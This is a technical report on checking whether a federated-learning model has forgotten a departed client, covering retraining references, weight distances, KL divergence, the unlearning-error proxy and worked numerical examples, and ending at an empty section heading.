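# Checking whether a federated model has forgotten a client: weight distance, output divergence and influence scores

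## What has to be checked, and against which reference

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. A central server sends the current model to the participants, called clients. Each client trains the model further on its own data and sends it back, and the server averages the returned models. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method with phones in mind, because the photos and typed text on them are useful for training but often too private to upload. The method also suits hospitals or banks that want a joint model without pooling their records.

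A hospital may withdraw from a consortium, a person may invoke the right to erasure in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, or the server's operator may want to expel a client that sent corrupted updates. In each case, the server has no copy of the client's training data to delete, because the data never left the client. But the data has left a trace in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. Removing that trace is called federated unlearning. Most methods for doing so are approximate, so someone has to check the result. The checks compare weights, compare outputs, or estimate how much the client's examples still contribute. Their results are hard to interpret until the checker has decided what a model that has forgotten the client would look like.

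### One round of federated averaging

The standard training algorithm, federated averaging, searches for weights that minimize the average loss over all clients' examples. The loss measures how wrong the predictions are.

At the start of a round the server draws a random subset of the clients and sends them the current weights w. Each of these clients splits its data into small batches. For each batch b it moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss ℓ on that batch:

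w ← w − η ∇ℓ(w; b)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. After a fixed number of passes over its data, client k returns its own version of the weights, wₖ. The server then forms the average

w_new = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

where nₖ is the number of examples that client k holds and n is the total over the clients in the sum. With two clients holding 300 and 100 examples, the new weights are three quarters of the larger client's plus one quarter of the smaller one's. McMahan and colleagues write the sum over all clients, which fits as it stands when everybody takes part. Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Unlearning*, assume full participation for small federations of organisations. When the server has drawn only some of the clients, the sum and n cover only those.

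Removing a client from a single round only requires dropping its term and rescaling the remaining shares to add up to one. In the notation of *Federated Unlearning* (2024), an analysis of stability and fairness in client removal, a remaining client's share p becomes p/(1 − P), where P is the combined share of the clients that left.

However, training runs for many rounds, and after the first one every client starts from weights that the leaving client helped to set. The other clients' later updates therefore also depend on the leaving client, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) call knowledge permeation in *A Survey on Federated Unlearning*. Subtracting the leaving client's own updates from the final model does not remove that dependence. Going back to the last model before the client joined would remove it, but would also discard all the training since.

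### Removing a client, an example or a class

Romandini, Mora and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Federated Unlearning*, distinguish client removal, which covers everything one client contributed, from two related tasks. In sample removal, a client stays in the federation but wants some of its examples forgotten. In class removal, the model has to forget a whole category, such as all pictures of one kind of bird, whichever clients hold them. *From Adaptive Query Release to Machine Unlearning* (2023) compares removing a client to removing a single data point in ordinary unlearning, and the resulting model should be as if the client had been absent.

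Removing a class and removing a client call for different results. After class removal, accuracy on the removed class should ideally be zero, with the model's answers scattered over the remaining classes. When a client is removed, other clients usually still hold examples of its classes. If it held pictures of cats and dogs, others probably do too, and a model that fails on the removed client's cats has lost something it learned from their data. The two tasks are the same only when the removed client held every example of a class and nothing else.

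### The original, the retrained and the unlearned model

The original model is the shared model before removal, trained with the leaving client. The retrained model is trained from scratch, using the same federated process, with only the remaining clients. The unlearned model is what a removal method produces from the original.

Retraining serves as the reference for complete forgetting because it never uses the forget data, meaning the leaving client's training data. But it is resource-intensive, which is why removal methods exist, and it may be impossible if clients from earlier rounds have gone offline. Halimi and colleagues offer a typical shortcut. The leaving client trains to raise its own loss instead of lowering it, while keeping the weights within a fixed distance of the average of the other clients' models. The remaining clients then train for a few ordinary rounds. This cut communication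 by a factor of 5 to 24 compared with retraining. The distance limit is needed because the usual loss has no upper bound, so the client could otherwise keep raising it until the model was close to random and had lost everything it learned from the other clients as well.

The unlearned model should therefore be close to the retrained model, and Romandini and colleagues define this closeness formally. Let g be a function that extracts information from a model's weights. The two models are indistinguishable if the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the distributions of g's outputs for them is zero, and approximately indistinguishable if it is below a small threshold ε. KL divergence (formula below) measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

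Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, give a stricter-looking version, borrowed largely from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation reveals about any one person's data. They wrote it for a competition in which nearly 1,200 teams tried to remove people's face images from an age predictor. For every set R of possible models it requires

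Pr(retrained model in R) ≤ e^ε · Pr(unlearned model in R) + δ

and the same inequality with the two models exchanged. If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, no set of models is more than about 10.5% likelier to come out of one procedure than out of the other. With both at zero the two procedures produce the same distribution, which is exact unlearning.

A real check covers far less than "every set R". It uses one readout, such as accuracy or a distance between weights, and a pass means only that this readout did not separate the models. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes approximation in parameters from approximation in behaviour. An unlearned model may behave like a retrained one on the forget data while its weights are quite different. The paper cites work by Jeon and colleagues in which a model passed one verification criterion and failed another, which can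 happen even when both checks are calculated correctly.

### Why the reference is a distribution of models

Both definitions concern distributions of models, but a server that retrains once gets only one model. Models vary because training starts from random weights, the server draws clients at random in each round, and each client shuffles its batches. Repeating the training with a different random seed, the number that fixes these choices, gives somewhat different weights. In a live federation, clients also drop out and join, which no seed controls.

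In *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier with 10 clients on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then retrained it three times without one of the clients. The three retrained models classified 79.06%, 80.28% and 80.49% of the forget data correctly. A one-point difference between an unlearned model and one of these retrained models is therefore not evidence of incomplete forgetting. Results for single examples varied more than the averages, and some examples got a high probability for the correct class from one retrained model and a low one from another. The retrained models' weights were about as far from each other's as from the original model's.

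The unlearned model varies as well, and part of its variation comes from the original it started from. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, separate the two parts. Suppose an evaluator trains I original models and runs the removal method J times on each. The average score over all these runs then has variance

(1/I) · (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J)

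where σ²_train is the variance due to the original's training and σ²_unlearn the variance due to the removal itself. Repeating the removal (a larger J) shrinks only the second term. Common practice is nevertheless to start every run from a single original model.

The first term, the variance across original models, can be large. In class-removal experiments with 75 training seeds, one deterministic removal method had a standard deviation across originals of about 21 percentage points in accuracy on the forget data (the square root of the average variance). Retraining typically varied much less. Lanyon and colleagues worked mainly with centrally trained image classifiers, but they found the same problem in a federated ranking task. A checker who compares one unlearned model with one retrained model has only a single draw of each, and needs a statistical test to interpret the difference.

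### Is there anything to forget?

Checking whether a model has forgotten a client is useful only if one client among a hundred leaves a measurable trace. Romandini and colleagues tested this by training an image classifier with and without a particular client. In their main case, they divided the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, evenly among 100 clients, ten of which took part in each of 100 rounds. The model was a vision transformer with about 3.6 million weights, pretrained on a large general image collection. They repeated the comparison on photographs of aircraft and of birds, and with skewed data, where clients hold different mixtures of classes.

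| Data | Test accuracy without the client | Test accuracy with the client | Accuracy on the client's data without it | Accuracy on the client's data with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, even | 79.37% | 78.72% | 76.80% | 87.00% |
| Aircraft, even | 68.53% | 68.83% | 66.00% | 90.00% |
| Birds, even | 69.4% | 70.66% | 68.00% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, skewed | 70.90% | 70.98% | 67.34% | 94.60% |
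| Aircraft, skewed | 54.64% | 58.36% | 58.82% | 88.24% |
| Birds, skewed | 59.13% | 57.37% | 57.3% | 83.78% |

Test accuracy on evenly distributed CIFAR-100 is almost the same with and without the client, and slightly higher without it. The client's trace shows up on its own 500 training images, of which the original model classifies 435 correctly and the retrained model 384, a difference of 51 images, or 10.2 percentage points.

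The survey gives one figure per cell with no measure of spread, and an aircraft client holds only about 100 images, so the smaller differences in the table may well be noise. The gaps on the client's own data are less likely to be noise, because they exceed 10 points in every row and 20 points in all but the first.

The retrained model's score of 76.80% on the leaving client's images matters as much as the gap. It is close to the model's 79.37% on test images, as expected, because both sets contain new images of classes the model has learned. A perfectly unlearned model should also score about 76.80% on the client's images, and one that scored 40% would have been damaged.

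Wei and colleagues attribute the retained accuracy to overlap between the forget data and the remaining data (the training data of all other clients). They argue that a removal method should keep the overlapping knowledge. Erasing it would most harm the remaining clients whose data resemble the leaving client's, and further training would often restore it.

Evaluations do not always use the same reference throughout. *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* (2026) uses retraining as the reference for one of its privacy measures but treats lower accuracy on the leaving client's data as stronger removal. Its experiments remove a client whose labels were deliberately falsified. If accuracy is measured against those labels, the two standards nearly agree, because a model trained without them is unlikely to reproduce them. With correctly labelled data, the standards conflict once accuracy falls below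 about that of the retrained model, because a further drop still counts as stronger removal but moves the model further from the retraining reference.

Matching that accuracy is not sufficient either, because a model can match it overall and still remember a good deal of the forget data. Wei and colleagues define a forget example's memorisation score as the probability that the original model classifies it correctly minus the average probability that retrained models do. On evenly distributed CIFAR-100 with 10 clients, the retrained models' accuracy was 81.37% on all the forget data, but only 23.20% on the 5% of examples with the highest scores. One removal method based on second-order information about the loss had an accuracy of 81.99% on all the forget data and 47.47% on those high-scoring examples.

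Some of this contrast may come from the sorting, because the top group consists of examples that retrained models tend to get wrong. If the same models were used for sorting and scoring, a fresh retrained model would probably score higher than 23.20%. This seems unlikely to account for the whole 24 points, since the method of Wei and colleagues scored 30.80% on the same group.

### The measures and their target values

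Two formulas underlie most of the checks. The Euclidean distance between two models with weights w and v is the ordinary straight-line distance, taken over all the weights at once:

‖w − v‖ = √( Σᵢ (wᵢ − vᵢ)² )

It is zero only when every weight matches. Liu and colleagues also list angle-based distances, which compare the directions of the two weight vectors and ignore their lengths.

For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the KL divergence is

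KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is zero when P and Q are equal and positive otherwise. It is infinite if Q gives zero probability to an outcome that has positive probability under P. Unlike a distance, it depends on the order of the two distributions. For P = (0.9, 0.1) and Q = (0.5, 0.5), KL(P‖Q) is 0.368 and KL(Q‖P) is 0.511. A reported KL divergence is therefore incomplete without the order and a statement of which distributions were compared. In work on unlearning, these may be predicted class probabilities, accuracies by class, or distributions over the weights themselves.

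Romandini and colleagues list fifteen measures for verifying forgetting, many of them based on attacks that try to detect the client's data. The five that compare weights, compare distributions of outputs or accuracies, or estimate influence are these:

| Measure | What it compares | Target value in the survey | Removal tasks the survey assigns it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight distance (Euclidean) | Weights of the unlearned and the retrained model | As low as possible | Sample, client |
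| KL divergence between weights | Weight distributions of the unlearned and the retrained model | 0 | Client |
| Uniform-output divergence | Predicted class probabilities on the forget data, and equal probabilities for all classes | As low as possible | Sample, client |
| Per-class accuracy divergence | Accuracies by class of the unlearned and the retrained model | As low as possible | Class |
| Influence score | Estimated effect of the forget examples on the model's predictions | 0 | Client |

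The survey also lists plain accuracy and loss on the client's data, with the retrained model's value as the target.

Most of these targets fit the definition of forgetting given above. Weight distance, the KL divergence between weights and the per-class accuracy divergence each compare the unlearned model with the retrained model, and each reaches zero when the two match on the property it measures.

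The uniform-output divergence does not use a retrained model. Its target is a model that cannot tell one class from another on the forget data, but the retrained model in the survey's own experiment classifies 76.80% of those data correctly, so it is very unlikely to spread its predictions evenly over the 100 classes. An influence score also requires no retrained model, because it estimates what retraining would change. This is useful in practice, because the party doing the checking often has no retrained model, and only the leaving client holds the forget data.

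### Three clients worked by hand

Each measure can be computed by hand for a very small federation. Clients A, B and C each hold 10 binary labels, of which 8, 5 and 2 are positive, respectively. The model has a single weight t and predicts a positive with probability 1/(1 + exp(−t)) for every example. The loss on a label is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The gradient of a client's average loss is then the predicted probability minus the client's share of positives.

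A round starts at t = 0, where the predicted probability is 0.50. Each client takes one step on all its data with a learning rate of 1. Client A has gradient 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 and returns 0.3. Client B returns 0 and client C returns −0.3. Their average is 0, so training has already converged. The original model predicts 0.50, which matches the 15 positive labels out of 30.

After client C leaves, the same round with only A and B gives an average of 0.15, and further rounds raise t to 0.619. The model at that point is the retrained model, and its predicted probability is 0.65, which matches the 13 positives among the 20 remaining labels. Because the loss has a single minimum, every retraining that runs long enough ends at the same point. The example therefore has no retraining variation, unlike any neural network.

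A quicker removal method takes one step from the original model, dividing the gradient on the remaining data by the curvature of the loss (Newton's method). The gradient at t = 0 is −0.15 and the curvature is 0.25, so the step ends at t = 0.600. A less accurate method moves in the right direction but twice as far as it should, to t = 1.238.

| Model | t | Predicted probability of a positive | Average loss on C's labels |
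|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Retrained | 0.619 | 0.65 | 0.926 |
| Unlearned, one step | 0.600 | 0.646 | 0.917 |
| Unlearned, overshooting | 1.238 | 0.775 | 1.245 |

The last column has the same problem as accuracy on the forget data. A checker who treats high loss on C's labels as the sign of forgetting will prefer the overshooting model to the one-step model, and even to the retrained one.

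## Measuring the distance between unlearned and retrained weights

A checker who has both an unlearned and a retrained model can compare all their weights directly, without using any client's data. In *Unrolling SGD*, Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021) call the Euclidean distance between the two models' weights the verification error. They recommend that removal methods try to reduce it, because under certain assumptions a small value also limits several other measures of forgetting. Wei and colleagues, however, conclude from their federated experiments that such distances do not work for evaluating unlearning. Much of the disagreement stems from how the retrained model is produced.

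### Computing the distance

The checker first retrains a model on the remaining data, with the same architecture and training settings as before. It then lists all the weights of the unlearned and retrained models in the same order, which turns each model into one long vector. For ResNet-18, the image classifier in most of the experiments below, each vector contains about 11.2 million numbers. The distance between the models is the Euclidean distance between these vectors.

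Saved model files often contain more than the trained weights. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, and store running averages of those signals along with a count of the batches processed. If two models' counts differ by a few hundred, the count can add more to the distance than all the weights combined. The checker should exclude the count and state whether the distance includes the running averages.

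A raw distance grows with the size of the network and the scale of its weights. Dividing by the length of the retrained model's vector gives a relative distance:

‖w_unlearned − w_retrained‖ / ‖w_retrained‖

Cosine similarity compares directions only:

cos(w, v) = (w · v) / (‖w‖ ‖v‖)

Here w · v is the sum of the products of matching weights. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Doubling every weight of a model leaves its cosine with any other model unchanged, although its predictions may change a lot. Some papers report the cosine on a scale from 0 to 1, so a checker should state which scale applies.

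The same formulas also work on individual layers. The squared layer distances add up to the squared total distance, so large layers dominate the total. In ResNet-18, three of the last convolutional layers have about 2.4 million weights each and together hold nearly two thirds of the network's weights, while the final layer for ten classes has about 5,000. A change confined to the final layer can therefore be too small to notice in the total.

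FedAU, one of the removal methods that Wei and colleagues tested, retrains only the final classification layer, so every earlier layer stays exactly as far from the retrained model as it was in the original. A table of relative distances by layer would show this, whereas the total distance would show only that the weights had hardly changed.

### Distance remaining and distance moved

Papers report two different quantities as the "parameter difference". One is the distance from the unlearned model to the retrained model, which should be small. The other is the distance the removal method moved the weights away from the original model, and no target value for it follows from the definition of forgetting. On the three-client example the two come out as follows:

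| Model | Weight t | Distance moved from the original | Distance from the retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0.619 |
| Retrained | 0.619 | 0.619 | 0 |
| Unlearned, one step | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.019 |
| Unlearned, overshooting | 1.238 | 1.238 | 0.619 |

The original model, before any removal, and the overshooting model are equally far from the retrained one but on opposite sides of it, so this distance can't tell them apart. The distance moved does separate them, but it makes the overshooting model look like the most thorough removal. The cosine doesn't help either, because with a single weight it depends only on the sign. Both unlearned models score 1, and the cosine is undefined for the original model because its weight is zero.

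A checker who has all three models can compute how much of the way from the original o to the retrained model r the unlearned model u has covered:

((u − o) · (r − o)) / ‖r − o‖²

This measure is 0 for the original model, 0.97 for the one-step model and 2 for the overshooting one. In a model with many weights, unlearning can also move the weights off the line through the original and retrained models. The measure misses that movement, so the distance from the retrained model should be reported with it.

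*VERIFI* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2022), a comparison of removal and verification methods, measured how far the shared model's weights moved between the start and end of each removal. For CIFAR-10, the model was a ResNet-18 trained in a federation of 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The last column below was calculated for this report, not taken from the paper, using the triangle inequality. If a method moved the weights by m and retraining moved them by 29.37, the distance between the two resulting models is at least the difference between those numbers and at most their sum. This assumes that both movements started from the same original model.

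| What happened to the leaving client | Distance moved | Implied distance from the retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Client stays and training continues | 1.55 | 27.8 to 30.9 |
| Client leaves, nothing else done | 1.44 | 27.9 to 30.8 |
| Retraining from the start | 29.37 | 0 |
| Retraining from a stored intermediate model | 1.48 | 27.9 to 30.9 |
| Subtracting calibrated gradients | 1.52 | 27.9 to 30.9 |
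| Subtracting generated gradients | 1.47 | 27.9 to 30.8 |
| Subtracting the client's own gradients | 1.49 | 27.9 to 30.9 |
| Shrinking the client's update, enlarging the others' | 3.47 | 25.9 to 32.8 |
| Adding noise | 334.33 | 305.0 to 363.7 |

The three gradient-subtraction methods moved the weights by about 1.5, no further than ordinary training did while the client was still taking part. Gao and colleagues conclude that the parameter difference cannot verify most of the methods, except noise, full retraining and their own scaling method. The implied distances support the first half of that conclusion, since after gradient subtraction the model was about as far from the retrained one as the original was.

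A small change in the weights does not prove that unlearning failed, though. Retraining from a stored intermediate model also moved the weights by only 1.48, yet it ranked among the more effective methods on other checks in the same work. Wei and colleagues add that when the leaving client's data closely resemble the other clients' data, the original and unlearned models may differ very little in their weights because there is little to change.

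### Why added noise moves the weights furthest

Noise should not count as an exception. It moved the weights more than eleven times as far as retraining did, and a checker who took movement as evidence of forgetting would prefer it to the reference itself. The size of the movement has a simple explanation. Squared changes add up over the weights, so independent noise with standard deviation s on each of d weights produces a distance of about

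s · √d

Gao and colleagues set the method's privacy parameter to 0.1. Their formula does not give the noise as a standard deviation, but a standard deviation of 0.1 per weight would produce a distance of about 335 (0.1 × √11,200,000), which is close to the result. Retraining changed the weights by a root-mean-square average of only about 0.009 each.

The results were similar on the other two datasets, again with ResNet-18. Noise moved the weights by 334.28 on chest X-rays and 334.43 on faces, while retraining moved them by 91.22 and 109.03. Across all three image datasets, the retraining distance varied almost fourfold, but the noise distance stayed nearly constant. The noise distance therefore depends on the noise setting and the size of the network, and contains next to no information about the client.

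The noise also doesn't point towards the retrained model, because in a space with millions of dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance. By Pythagoras, the noisy model should then be about √(334.33² + 29.37²) ≈ 336 from the retrained one, over eleven times as far as the original model is.

No distance threshold carries over from one task to another. On a speech-recognition task with a smaller network, full retraining moved the weights by 5.09 and doing nothing moved them by 2.23. On the X-ray task, the scaling method moved the weights by 5.54, more than full retraining did on the speech task.

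Even when the unlearned model's distance from the retrained model is measured correctly, it needs to be compared with the original model's distance from the retrained model. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization*, removed one of ten clients from a CIFAR-10 classifier and reported a relative distance of 0.032 from the retrained model. Their algorithm caps the size of its update, with a scaling factor of 0.01, so the unlearned model probably stayed near the original. If so, the original was already close to the retrained model, and much of the 0.032 reflects differences between the two training runs rather than the effect of the removal.

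Comparing variants of one method is safer. When Mahdavi and colleagues dropped the rule that gives a zero update to clients with no data to forget, the relative distance rose from 0.032 to 0.089. Both distances are measured from the same reference, so the increase suggests that the rule kept the model closer to it.

### Verification error and what it implies

The case for minimizing verification error is that sufficiently close weights produce similar outputs, though the converse need not hold. A network's outputs change continuously with its weights, so on a fixed set of inputs, the unlearned model's outputs approach the retrained model's as the distance between their weights shrinks to zero. For small distances, the difference in outputs is at most a constant times the distance. The constant depends on the network and the inputs, and nobody knows it in advance for a large model, so this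 argument does not establish how small the distance must be.

Thudi and colleagues also prove a bound for whole distributions of weights, a comparison the next section covers. The bound holds when the removal update depends only on the starting weights and the order of the data, and when random noise in training is the same with and without the removed example. The proof covers batches of one example. Amnesiac machine learning, a method that logs training updates and later reverses those that involved the removed data, does not meet these conditions because its updates depend on the intermediate weights.

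Unlearned models closer to the retrained model also did not tend to have lower privacy risk scores. This common privacy measure estimates how likely an example is to have been in the training data. Thudi and colleagues computed it for the removed example across 27 sets of original, retrained and unlearned models with different training settings, using amnesiac machine learning to remove the example. The score's correlation with the verification error was −0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100.

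### The unlearning error, a proxy without retraining

The most obvious drawback of verification error is that computing it requires retraining a model, which could simply be deployed in place of the unlearned one. Thudi and colleagues therefore derive a substitute, the unlearning error, from how training accumulates updates.

Write gᵢ(w) for the gradient of the loss on batch i at weights w. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the plain training rule from the previous section, takes a first step from the starting weights w₀:

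w₁ = w₀ − η g₀(w₀)

The second step uses the gradient at w₁, which already depends on the first batch. A first-order Taylor expansion expresses that gradient through quantities at w₀:

g₁(w₁) ≈ g₁(w₀) − η H₁ g₀(w₀)

H₁ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on batch 1, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Putting the two steps together gives

w₂ ≈ w₀ − η (g₀(w₀) + g₁(w₀)) + η² H₁ g₀(w₀)

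After t steps there are still two kinds of terms. The first is a plain sum of gradients at the starting weights, in which the order of the batches makes no difference. An example that training used in m passes, with batches of size b, contributes the same gradient m times, and one addition takes it out again:

w_unlearned = w_t + (η m / b) ∇ℓ(w₀; x)

This is the removal method that Thudi and colleagues propose, and it costs a single gradient computation.

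The remaining terms combine the Hessian of each batch with the gradients of all the batches before it. They represent knowledge permeation, the dependence of later updates on earlier ones. Removing an example from them exactly would take about one Hessian-vector product per training step. With batches of one example, that takes at least as much computation as training did. The method leaves these terms in place, and the unlearning error estimates their size.

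Two simplifications lead to the estimate. The derivation keeps only the terms in η², since η is usually well below 1. It then assumes that the weights travelled at a steady pace from w₀ to w_t, so that the gradients before step i account for a share i/t of the whole journey. With σ_avg for the largest singular value of the Hessian (its strongest curvature), averaged over the batches, the result is

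e = η² · (‖w_t − w₀‖ / t) · σ_avg · (t² − t)/2

The distance ‖w_t − w₀‖ already contains one factor of η, so a careful substitution would leave η in front instead of η². At a fixed learning rate, this changes the scale of e but not the ranking of models.

### How well the proxy works

To test the proxy, Thudi and colleagues trained a model for a number of steps and then continued training from those weights twice, once with all the batches and once without the first batch. The second run produced the retrained model. Both runs used the same later batches, so the removed batch was the only intended difference between them. Across 160 training settings, the correlation between unlearning error and verification error was 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.88 on CIFAR-100.

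The proxy ranks training set-ups well but does not estimate the distance. In an experiment with DistilBERT, a small language model trained further to classify film reviews, the unlearning error was 85.10 and the verification error was 4.35. A penalty that kept the weights closer to their starting point reduced the unlearning error to 8.91 and the verification error to 0.57. Under the strongest penalty, the unlearning error fell from 5.60 to 2.57, while the verification error rose slightly from 0.43 to 0.48. Over the whole series, the ratio of unlearning error to verification error fell from about 20 to about 5.

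A more basic limitation is that the unlearning error cannot show whether a particular removal succeeded, because its formula uses neither the removed data nor the unlearned model. It gives the same number for every client, and the same number before and after the removal. Thudi and colleagues present this as an advantage, because a developer can learn in advance how hard removal will be and adjust the training accordingly.

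The derivation also assumes a constant learning rate, no data augmentation (training on altered copies of the examples), and plain SGD without momentum or adaptive variants such as Adam. Federated training often breaks these conditions. Wei and colleagues, for instance, trained with Adam and let each client make three passes over its data before the server averaged. Several local steps followed by averaging are not equivalent to one sequence of SGD steps, so the formula would need a new derivation. The server would also have to ask the clients for the curvature values, because it doesn't have their batches.

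Even where the conditions hold, Thudi and colleagues concede that they have no scale for "how much is enough". Both errors can show which of two set-ups does better, but neither has a threshold at which the data count as forgotten.

### Two retrained models, as far apart as strangers

Wei and colleagues rejected weight distance after measuring it on the ten-client CIFAR-10 models from the previous section, one original and three retrained ResNet-18 networks. Two of the retrained models were 141.913 apart, slightly more than the 141.757 between one of them and the original.

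By this measure, the original model is about 0.1% closer to complete forgetting than a second fully retrained model is. It should have been farther away, because it classified 99.37% of the forget data correctly, while the three retrained models classified about 80% correctly.

The cosine similarities between retrained models were close to zero, which explains the near-identical distances. For any two vectors,

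‖w − v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖² − 2 ‖w‖ ‖v‖ cos(w, v)

If the cosine is zero, the distance depends only on the lengths of the two vectors. Two perpendicular vectors of length 100 are 141.4 apart, so the models in this experiment must have had lengths of roughly 100. The distance between any two of them then reflects the lengths of their weight vectors and hardly depends on which clients took part. An unlearned model at a distance of 141 would look as good as a fresh retraining, and so would a model that had forgotten nothing.

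The experiment covers one architecture, one dataset and a single original model, so it does not show that weight distance always fails. But it is the most direct evidence available for a checker who retrains independently and compares the result with an ordinary neural network, and it suggests that the distance will be uninformative.

### The same function with different weights

One reason for such distances is that many different weight vectors produce exactly the same predictions. A network with one input x and two hidden neurons is enough to show it. Let each neuron output its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise, a rule known as ReLU, and let the network compute

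f(x) = 3 · ReLU(1 · x) + 1 · ReLU(−2 · x)

For x = 1 the output is 3, and for x = −1 it is 2. Listed with the input weights first, the weights are (1, −2, 3, 1). Now swap the two neurons along with their connections. The weights become (−2, 1, 1, 3), while the sum has the same two terms in the other order, so the output is identical for every x. The Euclidean distance between the two lists is

√(3² + 3² + 2² + 2²) = √26 ≈ 5.10

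The two models' weight vectors each have a length of 3.87, and the cosine between them is 0.13. The models are very different by weight distance, although no test of their outputs could distinguish them.

Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. This property is called permutation symmetry. A layer with n neurons has n! orderings, which is more than 3.6 million for ten neurons. ReLU networks have a second symmetry: doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights also leaves the function unchanged. Thudi and colleagues use permutation symmetry to show that equal outputs do not imply equal weights. Mahdavi and colleagues cite it as one reason for judging removal by outputs, though they also report the relative distance between weights.

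A checker can reorder one network's neurons to match the other's before measuring the distance between their weights. Git Re-Basin, a technique that Mahdavi and colleagues cite, searches for such an ordering. Reordering reduces the part of the distance that comes only from neuron order, but two training runs usually differ in other ways too.

A neural network's loss has many low points, and the one a run reaches depends on the random choices made in training. Thudi and colleagues point out that even runs with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order can end at different weights because of rounding in parallel computation. Wei and colleagues found that their original and retrained models were in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. A model can successfully unlearn a client while staying in the original model's basin, and its weights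 would then still be far from those of a retrained model in another basin.

### When the distance is informative

If the loss has only one minimum, as in the three-client example, there is no retraining variation to confuse the result. A strongly convex loss, which curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount μ, has only one minimum. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has such a loss. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (Chang and Khanna, 2026) cites theoretical studies of linear models and of logistic regression that analyse forgetting through distances or differences between weights.

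For such models the checker does not even have to retrain. If F is the average loss on the remaining data, then

‖w − w_retrained‖ ≤ ‖∇F(w)‖ / μ

Each remaining client computes the gradient of its own loss at the unlearned weights, and the server averages these gradients, weighting each by the client's amount of data. The norm of this average, divided by μ, is an upper bound on the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights.

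In the three-client example, the curvature between the original and the retrained model is never below 0.2275. At the original weights, the gradient on the data of A and B is −0.15, which means the distance is at most 0.659. The true distance is 0.619. At the one-step weights, the gradient is about −0.0043, which gives a limit of 0.0191 and a true distance of 0.0190. The gradient's sign also shows the direction to the retrained model, which the distance does not. The gradient is negative at the original weights and positive, at 0.125, for the overshooting model, so the original model has to move further in the same direction and the overshooting model has to move back.

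Neural networks have no such limit, because their gradient can be close to zero at many different low points. The first way to make the retrained model more comparable is to start retraining from the same initial weights as the original. Gao and colleagues did this, and their retrained CIFAR-10 model was 29.37 from the original. The distance was about 142 in an experiment by Wei and colleagues with the same architecture and dataset. The two experiments also differed in the number of clients and the training settings, so the shared initial weights may explain only part of the gap.

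The second measure is to match the remaining random choices. This means drawing the same clients in every round, apart from the leaving one, and giving each client's batches the same order as before. A single random seed for the whole run is not enough, because removing the leaving client's draws shifts every later draw. Separate seeds for each client and round avoid this. The checker also has to decide how to handle rounds in which the server originally drew the leaving client. Leaving its place empty keeps the other clients' participation unchanged, whereas a substitute adds an update that the original run never had.

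Matching becomes less effective as training goes on. In the paired runs of Thudi and colleagues, the verification error grew with the number of steps after the removed batch. A client that joined in round 5 of 200 will therefore tend to produce a larger distance than one that joined in round 190, even if the removal method works equally well on both, so distances from different removal requests are not directly comparable.

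For a single request, it is useful to compare how far the unlearned and original models each are from the same matched retrained model. Repeating the retraining with identical seeds shows how much distance rounding alone produces. If the unlearned model is clearly closer than the original, and its distance is near that produced by rounding, the removal has nearly reproduced the result of training without the client. If it is no closer, the method has not moved the weights towards this particular retrained model, but it may still have forgotten the client by reaching a different set of weights.

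## Comparing distributions of weights instead of single models

Even with matched seeds, a distance between one unlearned and one retrained model depends on which pair the random choices happened to produce. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, compare all the models that each procedure could produce. Training followed by removal gives one distribution over weight vectors, retraining gives another, and the measure of what remains is

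KL( P(unlearned weights) ‖ P(retrained weights) )

The reference may also be the retrained weights after a further step, such as adding noise, as long as that step does not use the forget data. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, each about 1.44 bits. Golatkar and colleagues worked with centrally trained models, but the definition does not depend on who held the data.

### Why a small value covers every readout

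A checker who compares accuracies looks at one function of the weights, and an attacker may look at a different one. The data-processing inequality covers them all. For any function f,

KL( P(f(unlearned)) ‖ P(f(retrained)) ) ≤ KL( P(unlearned) ‖ P(retrained) )

Suppose training can end in only four models. The removal method produces them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and retraining produces them with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The divergence between the two distributions is 0.456. If a test groups the first model with the second and the third with the fourth, it compares (0.7, 0.3) with (0.3, 0.7), and the measured divergence is 0.339. If it groups the first with the fourth and the second with the third, both distributions become (0.5, 0.5), and the measured divergence is zero.

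Golatkar and colleagues use the log-sum inequality to prove that pooling models can cancel differences between the distributions but never create new ones. If the divergence between the weight distributions is zero, nobody holding the model can guess better than chance whether its training included the forget data.

However, a method can bring the divergence to zero just by replacing every model, including the reference, with the same fixed weights. Golatkar and colleagues therefore minimize the loss on the remaining data plus the divergence multiplied by a constant λ, which sets the trade-off between the two.

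### The Gaussian case

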